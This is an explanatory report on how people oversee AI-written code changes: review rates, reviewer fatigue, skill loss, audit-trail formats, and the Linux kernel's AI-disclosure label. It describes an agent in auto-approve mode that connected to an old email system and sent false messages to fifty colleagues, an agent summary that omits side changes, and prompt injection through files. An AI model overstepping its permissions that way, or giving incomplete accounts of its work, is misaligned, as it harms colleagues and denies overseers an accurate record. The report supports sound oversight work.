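# Audit trails, continuous stress-testing and pause-and-learn reviews for AI-generated software changes

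## How AI-written code reaches production and where people can step in

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes with little step-by-step direction. The coding assistants of a few years ago suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. An agent takes a task in ordinary language, explores the existing code and returns a finished change, so the programmer now mostly directs and checks the work. An AI-written change is any code modification produced wholly or mostly by a coding agent, regardless of who submits it.

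Checks on AI-written code can easily become a formality, and three safeguards address that risk. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets others reconstruct who or what changed the code, how, and on whose authority. Stress-testing means deliberately trying to make code, a running system or a review process fail, and trying again as it changes. A pause-and-learn session, a practice from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, is a structured team discussion held at a milestone while the project is still under way. All three apply along the route a change takes from someone's request to production, the live system that customers use.

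### The path of one change

Software teams call that route the software development life cycle. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, summarises it as running from planning through coding and testing to release. An invented example illustrates the stages.

An online shop has a payment service that asks an outside card processor to charge customers' cards. Sometimes the processor doesn't respond. It may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card but the confirmation was lost. The shop's code cannot determine which happened, so it waits thirty seconds and tries again with the same reference number, called an idempotency key. The processor uses this number to identify the second request as a repeat and charges the card only once. This works well, except that many customers close the page before the thirty seconds are over.

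An engineer on the payments team tells a coding agent that too many payments fail when the processor is slow, and asks it to make the retries faster and more reliable. A person has more influence at this step, for less effort, than at any later one, because they could add one sentence stating what must never happen. The engineer doesn't mention that customers must never be charged twice, a rule nobody has written down because everyone on the team knows it.

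The agent then works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that leaves the shared version untouched. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and revises, saving its progress in commits, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) defines as incremental saved changes to code. People can watch the session, ask the agent to explain a step, or interrupt it. They have fewer natural occasions to do so than before. Anthropic (2025) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, took about 20 actions between human inputs, up from about 10 six months earlier.

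Harm can occur at this stage, before anyone has proposed a change to the shared code. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), Google engineer Lee Boonstra describes asking an agent to create a button and leaving the agent in a mode that approves every action automatically. The agent made the button, clicked it, connected to an outdated email system without safeguards, and sent false messages to fifty colleagues. Her remedy was a policy engine, a program that checks permission before the agent may use any tool.

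In the payment example, the agent stays within its bounds. It cuts the wait to two seconds and reorganises the retry code so that each attempt builds a new request. The old code created the reference number once, before the first attempt, but the new code creates one for every attempt, so the processor cannot connect the second charge with the first.

The agent's work next becomes a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that people can review before it joins the shared code. Reviewers see the old and new lines side by side, with a description and room for comments. They can ask why a line changed, or send the whole request back as too big to judge. The payment change runs to 400 lines because the agent also tidied neighbouring files. Its description, "improves retry speed and reliability", is accurate but doesn't mention the tidying. Boonstra once submitted a pull request too large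 for any single reviewer to grasp. When the team tried to split it, the pieces depended on one another and waited on reviewers in different time zones, and by the end of the week the shared code was broken. The team now attaches to every pull request an AI-generated guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it looks. The guide saves reading time, but a reviewer who relies on it will tend to miss whatever it leaves out.

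Opening a pull request usually starts the automated tests, small programs that run the code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A failed test can block the change before any person looks at it. People control which situations the tests cover. The payment team's tests replace the real processor with a stand-in that either accepts a charge or refuses it. They never simulate a processor that takes the money but sends no response, so every test passes.

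Next, someone other than the submitter reads the change, asks questions, and then either requests corrections or signs off, which records them by name as answerable for the approval. Some companies also use automated review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can join the shared code. The reviewer of the payment change has nine other pull requests waiting, sees that the tests passed, skims the 400 lines and approves. Boonstra's team encountered a similar problem, called approval fatigue, in which developers clicked "Approve" by reflex under a steady stream of small requests. The team also lets reviewers approve on condition that the tests pass, to avoid twelve-hour delays between time zones. This is sensible when the tests are good, but it would not have helped with the payment change, because the tests missed the same problem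 as the reviewer.

Merging means accepting a proposed change into the shared code. Before the merge, someone can stop the change with a click, though doing so may be awkward. Afterwards, other people and agents build on it, so removing it may mean untangling their work too. Teams therefore often set the code platform to block any merge that lacks a sign-off.

In a staged release, a careful team puts a merged change into service for a small share of traffic first and widens it only if measurements stay normal. This is meant to limit the blast radius, the number of users, systems or records a faulty change can harm. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 charges a day, 500 of them get no answer, and in 100 of those the processor has taken the money. With the new code on 1% of traffic, about one customer a day pays twice. That is too few to show up on any graph, so after a day the team widens the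 release to everyone.

The last stage is monitoring, the continuous measurement of the running system. People can still halt a release at this stage or roll it back to the previous version. The payment team sees the rate of failed payments fall, because the service now retries payments quickly, before customers leave, so the change looks like a success. The first warning comes from customers who find double charges on their card statements. If the support desk needs three days to connect the complaints, the service will have charged some 300 people twice by then. Rolling back stops new double charges, but somebody still has to find those customers and refund them.

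### How much code takes this path

The more changes arrive, the less often a person can give one real attention. The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate of their own productivity gain was about fourfold, and the company thinks even that is somewhat high.

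The caveat matters less for oversight than for economics. Reviewers still have to read lines that add little value, so a line count may overstate what engineers achieve but still be a fair guide to reviewers' workload. Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to treat the number with care. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had filed confidential papers for a share listing the week before, and that some observers suspected hype.

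Other large developers report broadly similar figures, with less detail on how they count. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approve it, according to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80% and added that it was hard to know what part AI did not write, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). The Microsoft figure in circulation dates from 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly said that AI generated 20 to 30% of code (MobileSyrup, 2026).

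The shares are lower elsewhere. DX (2026), which measures developers' work, found that AI generated 27.4% of merged code across more than 500 organisations in early 2026, up from 22%. The software company Sonar reported a higher average, 42% for 2025, but it asked 1,149 professionals to estimate how much of their code AI had generated or "significantly assisted", which is a looser category. EconoTimes pointed out in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) that no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

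GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is built, announced record activity in its yearly review, *Octoverse* (2026). In March 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests there. By September the share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests that month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is more than 3.5 million a day. Over the year to the end of September, developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests of all kinds.

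Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, found a much smaller share using a different method. It searched the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub around the start of December for visible signs of an agent, such as a co-author line, and found them in 17.8%. The sample is small and covers only public projects, so the two results may not conflict. But this method misses agents that leave no visible signs, and a reviewer looking at one of those pull requests would have the same difficulty telling what wrote it.

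For ordinary firms, the best evidence on how this volume affects reviewers comes from Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard. They used coding, task-tracking and calendar records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or never. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that teams closed, showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out one larger than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review: reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The 30% rise is much smaller than Anthropic's eightfold one, partly because it is an average over everyone in a firm that adopts the tools, including people who hardly use them. Yet Anthropic describes the same bottleneck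 in human review at its much higher volume.

### Three tests of meaningful engagement

Somebody has a chance to act at every stage of the path, but an approval in the log shows only that somebody clicked. A person's engagement with a change is meaningful only when they have the relevant information, the time and skill to understand it, and the power to stop the change. In the payment example, each person lacked at least one of these. The reviewer could have refused the change, but had nine other requests waiting and no note of the rule about reference numbers. The engineer on duty during the release had the skill and could have rolled it back in minutes, but was watching a graph that showed only good results. The support worker who took the first complaint knew that a customer had paid twice, but had no authority over the release.

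Skill is the hardest of these to see from outside. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. The rest of their work needed active supervision, and some worried that they were losing the deeper competence needed to supervise it. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that only someone with experience would notice. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people may well delegate more now, and the worry about fading skill grows with delegation. The people giving instructions are also changing. At OpenAI, staff in non-technical roles regularly use the company's agent, Codex, for coding tasks, and some may be unable to read the code it writes.

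An audit trail helps meet the test of information. With the original instruction and the agent's steps on record, the payment reviewer could have seen that the reference number had moved and asked why. Stress-testing mainly helps meet the test of time and skill. A simulated processor that took the money and then stopped responding would have produced a visible double charge, which anyone on the team could have understood in a minute without working through 400 lines of code. A pause-and-learn session helps meet the same test by giving the engineer, the reviewer and the support worker an hour to pool what they know. It helps meet the test of power only if they may hold the change until they have an answer. That power has to come from the organisation's rules on who may block a merge or halt a release, and from how it treats someone who does so on a hunch that turns out to be wrong.

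## What human review of AI-written changes catches and misses

Code platforms record what reviewers write and click but not what they read, so the payment reviewer's skim left the same record as a careful review. Most of what researchers know about human review of AI-written changes comes from such records. Surveys and a few small experiments provide some of the missing information.

### How often people leave a trace of review

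*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and a person visibly took part in the other 16%. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, rather than review in the ordinary sense. Another 65% counted as direct review, but this group included remarks as short as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

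Duma and colleagues warn that people may inspect a change without commenting, and their method counts a silent approval as no review. The share of changes that nobody read could therefore be well below 61%. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so open-source projects evidently review most changes lightly. Among the reviewed changes, 25% of the human-written ones had comments only from human reviewers, compared with 8% of the agents'. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so these figures don't establish that people become less careful when an agent wrote the code.

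*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

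The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close review, and they handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

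The firm's quality figures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also don't distinguish serious faults from minor ones. Rolling back the payment change, which charged some 300 customers twice, would count as one reversal, the same as removing a button of the wrong colour.

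### What reviewers comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, using data up to November 2025. Each conversation was about a particular block of changed lines. Only 6,519 began with a person reviewing an agent's code, so the findings about that group come from about 2% of the data and cover only the agents of 2025.

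More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked questions. Comments that sought to understand the code, for instance by asking why the author was removing something, made up 31% of their comments on human-written code but 17% on agent-written code. Perhaps reviewers expect less from an agent's explanation of itself, or assume that it had no particular reason for the change. Either way, they are less likely to ask the kind of question that would have exposed the payment fault, such as why the reference number had moved.

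Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. But projects also had to deal with some 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not use.

People exchanged 11.8% more comments per conversation when reviewing an agent's code than when reviewing a person's. Some of the extra discussion probably comes from the difficulty of dealing with an agent rather than from closer scrutiny. In one exchange that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked an agent to split up its change, and the agent offered to open a separate pull request but turned out to be unable to. That conversation ran to 16 turns. Across the data, 47.6% of conversations between people led to a related code change without further back-and-forth with an AI agent, compared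 with 17.5% when a person reviewed an agent's code.

The two studies of public projects counted comments and their consequences but not the number of faults reviewers let through, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### What reviewers say they need before approving

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-written kind. Asked what most often persuades them that they have checked a human-written change enough, 41% named tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% named their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 24% named tests and 55% named their own reasoning. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 19% would block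 a human-written change and 44% would block an AI-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of a human-written change for 15%, and of an AI-written change for 29%.

The respondents' doubts about tests make sense, because an agent that misunderstands a task can write a test containing the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. Respondents ran or inspected tests more often for AI-written changes, but they were less willing to accept a change just because its tests passed.

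In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to examine which changes reviewers are willing to spend time on. Respondents had to assume that all automated tests had passed. 52% would probably accept a person's refactor (a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI system's, the widest gap among eight types of change. The payment agent's reorganisation of the retry code looked like a refactor, but the problem was that it changed the code's behaviour. The researchers caution that the gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

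These demanding standards contrast with the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted, but the two findings don't contradict each other, because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, mostly from other workplaces. Reviewers may also know what a sound approval requires but lack the time to do it. In the survey, 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common.

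### Why attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how its effects could spread through a review. If an agent writes a polished description of a change but links it to the wrong task, and the person submitting the change accepts both, later summaries start from the wrong task and an automated tool may pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. This is an argument about a proposed system, without measurements. Some experimental evidence comes from people writing code. In a study by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Such misplaced confidence matters for review because the person who submits an AI-written change is its first reviewer.

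In experiments, telling reviewers that code is AI-written has not made them more lenient, which is evidence against the idea that they simply trust AI too much. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, which is a bias against AI. In an earlier laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 participants were poor at recognising machine-written code unaided. Those who knew its origin searched and verified more, and repaired the code better.

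Code complexity appears to be a bigger risk in review than who is said to have written the code. In a study by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The study varied both the complexity of the code and its stated author. The stated author had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. People who can't follow a change have little reason to doubt it if it looks tidy.

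AI output can also direct a reviewer's attention even when the reviewer doesn't trust it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers were given AI-generated reviews to work from. They looked in different places and found more minor problems, but they found no more serious ones and saved no time. If an AI reviewer had left six comments on the files that the payment agent tidied, the human reviewer would probably have spent those ten minutes checking the tidying.

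Reviewers of any change have to reconstruct reasoning they didn't do themselves, but when a person wrote the change, they can ask that person. Of the 158 survey respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, about 40% cited missing knowledge of the project and its constraints, and 30% cited unclear intent or doubt that the submitter understood the change. In the payment example, asking the engineer would have helped less than usual. The engineer had requested faster retries, and the agent chose where the code should create the reference number without any person having thought about it.

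Reviewer fatigue adds to these problems, because the volume of changes can overwhelm a team. About a quarter of the same 158 respondents mentioned the size and volume of AI-written changes.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a team can review μ changes a day and receives λ changes a day. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, changes arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and a single reviewer takes the changes in order. A change then takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to the end of its review, and the average number of changes waiting or under review is λ/(μ − λ). The figures below assume a capacity of 50 reviews in an eight-hour day.

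| Arrivals per day | Average time to finish | Changes in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 day (19 minutes) | 1 |
| 40 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 day (1 hour 36 minutes) | 9 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 25 arrivals a day to 40 adds half an hour to the wait, but going from 45 to 49, an increase of less than 10%, makes the wait five times as long. This happens because changes arrive in random bursts, and a team near capacity has hardly any slack to catch up after a busy hour. At 55 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about five a day, or a hundred in a working month. Real teams have several reviewers and uneven days, so the exact times will differ, but waits will still rise steeply near full capacity.

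The same formula shows why skimming is tempting. At 50 reviews a day, each takes 9.6 minutes on average. If a reviewer who receives 49 changes a day cuts that to 8 minutes, capacity rises to 60 reviews a day and the average time to finish drops from a full working day to about 44 minutes. The people waiting notice the faster turnaround but not the average of 96 seconds of reading lost from each review.

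To apply this model to the growth rates that He and colleagues measured, suppose the firm's reviewers could initially handle 50 reviews a day and received 40. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, they could handle 75, but at 3.1 times the old rate they would receive 124, so the backlog would grow by 49 a day. The share of changes reviewed by humans also fell from 89% to 68%, which would reduce the number they received to about 95 a day, still 20 more than they could handle. Yet the firm still merged changes at about the same rate as before. Under these assumptions, its reviewers can only have kept up by spending less time on each change, which fits the growth in silent approvals.

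Reviewers can also reduce the number of changes coming in for review by refusing to start on those that don't meet certain conditions. In the survey, two-thirds wanted an AI-written change to pass its tests before they would look at it, 65% said a vague, generic description makes them more likely to put off the review, and 51% said the same of a very large change that the submitter hasn't split up. By setting such conditions, reviewers return work to the submitter, who is usually better placed to do it. These conditions would not reliably have stopped the payment change, which passed every test and came with a short, accurate description.

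### What AI help does to the skill of reviewing

More time helps reviewers only if they can recognise a fault. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help hinders developers from acquiring that ability. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

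The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, about what is wrong with a piece of code and why, and smallest on questions about what code does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. This is a problem for reviewers, who can understand what a change does and still not see how it will fail.

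Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious participants might have learned more anyway.

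The experiment quizzed people on something new immediately after they had spent about an hour learning it. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and which supported Shen's research, acknowledges this limit in its summary and calls the results preliminary. The company sells coding agents, so it had no obvious interest in finding these results. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this.

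Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with the gains mainly among people who had asked for explanations. In another group of trials, with 1,222 participants in all, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions. This split resembles the one in the Trio experiment, so how people use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

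Reviewers also learn by reviewing code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what practitioners write online, describes a feedback loop in which large amounts of AI-written code lead to shallow reviews, reviewers learn little about the code, and they become worse at reviewing it. Some practitioners report the opposite, that checking AI-written code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. Both could be true, depending on how much time the reviewer has.

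### Whether people should still read every line

Some engineers conclude that people no longer need to review code line by line. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues this from personal practice. After years of reviewing by hand, Martin now follows a self-imposed rule never to read a line of the code that agents write. Martin argues that no number of human reviews ever guaranteed software without bugs, and in Martin's experience much of the effort went on style preferences and egos. In Martin's view, the question was always how many passes a change was worth, and AI has made extra passes easy to add. AI has also made bugs less of a problem, since the system that wrote the faulty code can usually repair it quickly.

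Martin would move human effort from reading code to the software's purpose. For a service that reports live football scores, the person writes down that users need correct scores, fast answers and no passwords in the logs. Agents turn these requirements into tests. Automated rules block known kinds of bad code, and AI reviewers built on different models from the coding agent's look for faults. The person then tries out the finished product as a user would. Since nobody reads the code, the checks have to come from somewhere other than the agent that wrote it, so Martin keeps control of the requirements. "It isn't safe to stop reading code," Martin writes, and presents doing so as an already accepted tradeoff for speed.

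Some evidence supports this position. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half, with no visible jump in reversals. The developers in Singh and colleagues' study missed more faults where the code was hard. If changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them carefully, reviewers who are required to read everything will in practice skim.

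The main weakness of relying on tests is that they can check only what somebody thought to require. In the payment example, nobody had written down that a customer must never pay twice. Martin accepts that several AI reviewers can all agree on the wrong thing if the requirements are wrong, and says that keeping requirements correct at this speed is not yet a fully solved problem. Reading the code is one of the few chances for a knowledgeable person to notice a missing requirement. They might see that the reference number had moved and remember what it was for. The payment reviewer did read the code to some extent and noticed nothing, so this argument supports code reading by people with enough time and knowledge.

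The argument that mistakes are easy to fix is also stronger for some software than for others. The next update corrects a wrong football score, but if a bug charges customers twice, the charges remain after the code is fixed, and some of those customers would not come back.

Martin concedes that review was also how people learned the code and kept up with one another's work, and that teams must now find another way to do both. Rahman and colleagues use the term "understanding and ownership debt" for what builds up when a team merges code that no person can explain or answer for. They infer this risk from their respondents' answers and did not measure it. If the debt is real, it weakens the monitoring that would replace reading the code, because an alarm is of limited use to an on-call engineer who doesn't know how the code works.

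A middle position between reading everything and reading nothing is that people should design and supervise the process. One proposal recommends planning review capacity as deliberately as a company plans its output. Managers would set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, and track the code that people no longer look at. Martin, who writes the requirements and tries out the product, already does much of this supervising. The remaining disagreement is over whether people should still closely read the changes that most deserve it.

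A manager supervising a process can accept a reassuring dashboard as readily as a reviewer accepts a tidy description, and needs debugging skill to question either. But supervising the process does let a team focus its limited reading time on code where a mistake would do harm. For the payment service, the team might require any change to the code that charges cards to be submitted separately from cleanup in other files and reviewed by someone who knows how that code works. The reviewer would then have had far fewer than 400 lines to read, including the reference number's new position.

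## What an audit trail of AI-written changes records

A reviewer who notices that the reference number has changed will usually look for the reason in the version history kept by git, the standard tool for tracking code. Each commit in that history records the changed lines, a name and email address, a date and a short message. The command git blame shows which commit last changed each line of a file and the name on that commit.

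For the payment change, that name is the engineer's, because the agent worked through the engineer's account. The history contains the 400 changed lines and the description "improves retry speed and reliability". It omits the engineer's instruction, the name of the model that wrote the code, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the tests it tried. Git blame can't distinguish a person's line from an AI system's, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out.

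Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the usual controls on software rely on an author who can answer questions later. After an agent's session ends, there is no such person to ask. Giving the agent the same instruction again may not show what it did, since it can take a different path the second time. Some problems also leave no trace in the code, such as the agent running on a model the company hadn't approved or obeying a hostile instruction hidden in a file it read (prompt injection).

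### Four levels of detail

The easiest thing to add to the version history is a label in the commit message, such as "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). People can then count AI-assisted commits and review them more closely. But the label applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't distinguish the new retry code from the tidying, or the agent's lines from any that the engineer corrected by hand.

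An audit trail can record which lines of a change came from an AI. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published a draft format for this in January 2026. A record in Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists the files in a change and, for each file, the ranges of lines that came from a particular conversation with an agent. It can also give the origin of each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation. To trace a line, a developer runs git blame to find the commit that last touched it, then looks in that commit's record for the range containing the line. Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so a range can also carry a fingerprint computed from its text, which still matches if someone moves the lines. Cursor supplies sample code that captures a trace whenever a file changes, so developers don't have to record it by hand.

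Much of the format is optional. The shortest valid record in the specification shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file and omits the model, conversation and commit. Cursor does not specify where teams should store the records or what should happen to them when developers rearrange the commit history, as they often do before a merge. The draft's sample records fail its own validation rule because their version numbers have three parts and the rule allows only two. In April 2026 Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption and advised teams to assess tools that use the format.

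A session log records the agent's whole run in order: the instruction, the agent's written reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the final reply. In the format that Kainan and Hershman propose, every log must identify the session and the harness and contain at least one timed event. The harness is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. The log can also list the requested model separately from the model that ran. The harness can report each event as it happens, or a recorder can copy the transcript that the harness already keeps. A proxy, which relays traffic between the agent and its model and tools, can record whatever passes through it without any support from the harness.

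On its own, a session log doesn't show which code came out of the session. An engineer might open five sessions for one change and abandon two of them. Agentic Process Evidence, the design named in the title of Kainan and Hershman's paper, links sessions to the code they produced. Because the commit doesn't exist when the work starts, the software waits until someone makes it, then gathers the logs of every session that edited the committed code and writes a statement connecting them to the commit. The statement names an accountable owner and can list the tools, the human reviewers and the documents in the agent's context. The software signs the statement so that later edits are detectable. A signed, machine-readable statement that something happened is called an attestation.

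A company could have a program read these statements before each release and block any change whose statement lacks a human reviewer or names an unapproved model. The program would only compare fields, so Kainan and Hershman leave out any check of whether the code meets a requirement written in prose. They also caution that a valid signature doesn't make a statement true or complete. The paper describes the components but doesn't report any use of them, so the design has no track record yet. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code and would benefit if companies wanted such records.

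### A sample record for the payment change

The invented record below combines a process statement with a few events from the session log. Its fields follow Kainan and Hershman's format, with simplified wording.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Commit 4e1c9a7, payment service |
| Owner | The engineer who gave the instruction |
| Reviewer | The colleague who signed off |
| Harness and model | Product and version; model requested; model that ran |
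| Task | Ticket 2207, "Payments fail when processor is slow" |
| Context | Retry code, existing tests, general coding guidelines |
| 10:02, instruction | Make retries faster and more reliable |
| 10:09, file edit | Wait before retry cut from 30 seconds to 2 |
| 10:11, file edit | Reference number now created inside the retry loop |
| 10:16, test run | 212 tests passed, using the stand-in processor |
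| 10:19, file edits | Formatting and renaming in six neighbouring files |
| 10:21, agent's summary | "Improves retry speed and reliability" |
| Result | Completed |

A reviewer could read this table in a minute, and the entry for 10:11 would give them something specific to ask about. But a real log might contain hundreds of events, and the format wouldn't mark that one as important, so someone would still have to know what the reference number is for.

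The context entry may be more useful, because it lets a reader notice what is missing. The agent read the coding guidelines, the tests and the old code, but nothing about the team's unwritten rule on double charges. Kainan and Hershman want organisations to be able to check, for any change, whether the agent had seen the context it needed. For the payment service, that check would have exposed the missing rule, but only if someone had first thought about which rules the agent ought to see.

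The record contains no reason for moving the reference number. The log could include the agent's written reasoning from around 10:11, but the agent might have made the edit while reorganising the loop and written nothing about it.

### What happened to the Linux kernel's label

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. Over the past year they have argued in public about how much to record when AI helps write a patch.

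The rules grew out of a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers concluded that a human must take responsibility for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to document this but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The text was released with Linux 7.0 in the spring of 2026.

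The firmest rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is that AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. Every kernel patch carries this line, with which the contributor certifies, under a short legal text called the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add it because only humans can legally make this certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

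The label was a separate requirement. At first, contributors had to name the agent and the exact model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a maintainer, objected that the kernel's history had started to serve as free advertising for AI companies, and asked what the detail was for. Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons on the kernel's mailing list. Developers could find the commits a particular model might have affected if a court ruled against it on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet could not guess whether the detail would ever prove useful for either purpose.

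Corbet also counted the labels in the first test version of Linux 7.2. He found them on 706 commits, about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Enforcement looked hard because, as another developer in the same discussion pointed out, contributors can deny having used AI, and even many signs of AI use in a patch aren't definite proof.

The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement, because many people ignored it, it advertised proprietary products, and nobody had a clear use for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to enforce it instead. In a message that Koolstra (2026) quoted, he said he didn't mind contributors making up a model name, as long as the label showed that they had used a model. Laurent Pinchart (2026) noted on the mailing list that a second kernel document would still ask for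 disclosure without the label.

Three weeks later Corbet circulated a compromise, Brauner's shorter label "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels from patches before accepting them. He asked whether the shorter form would be enough to end that practice, which seemed to undermine the whole policy. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested also recording how people had used the model, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would arguably have helped reviewers more than a model name, since a patch whose tests also came from AI needs a different kind of check. But the shorter label went into the Linux kernel documentation without those details.

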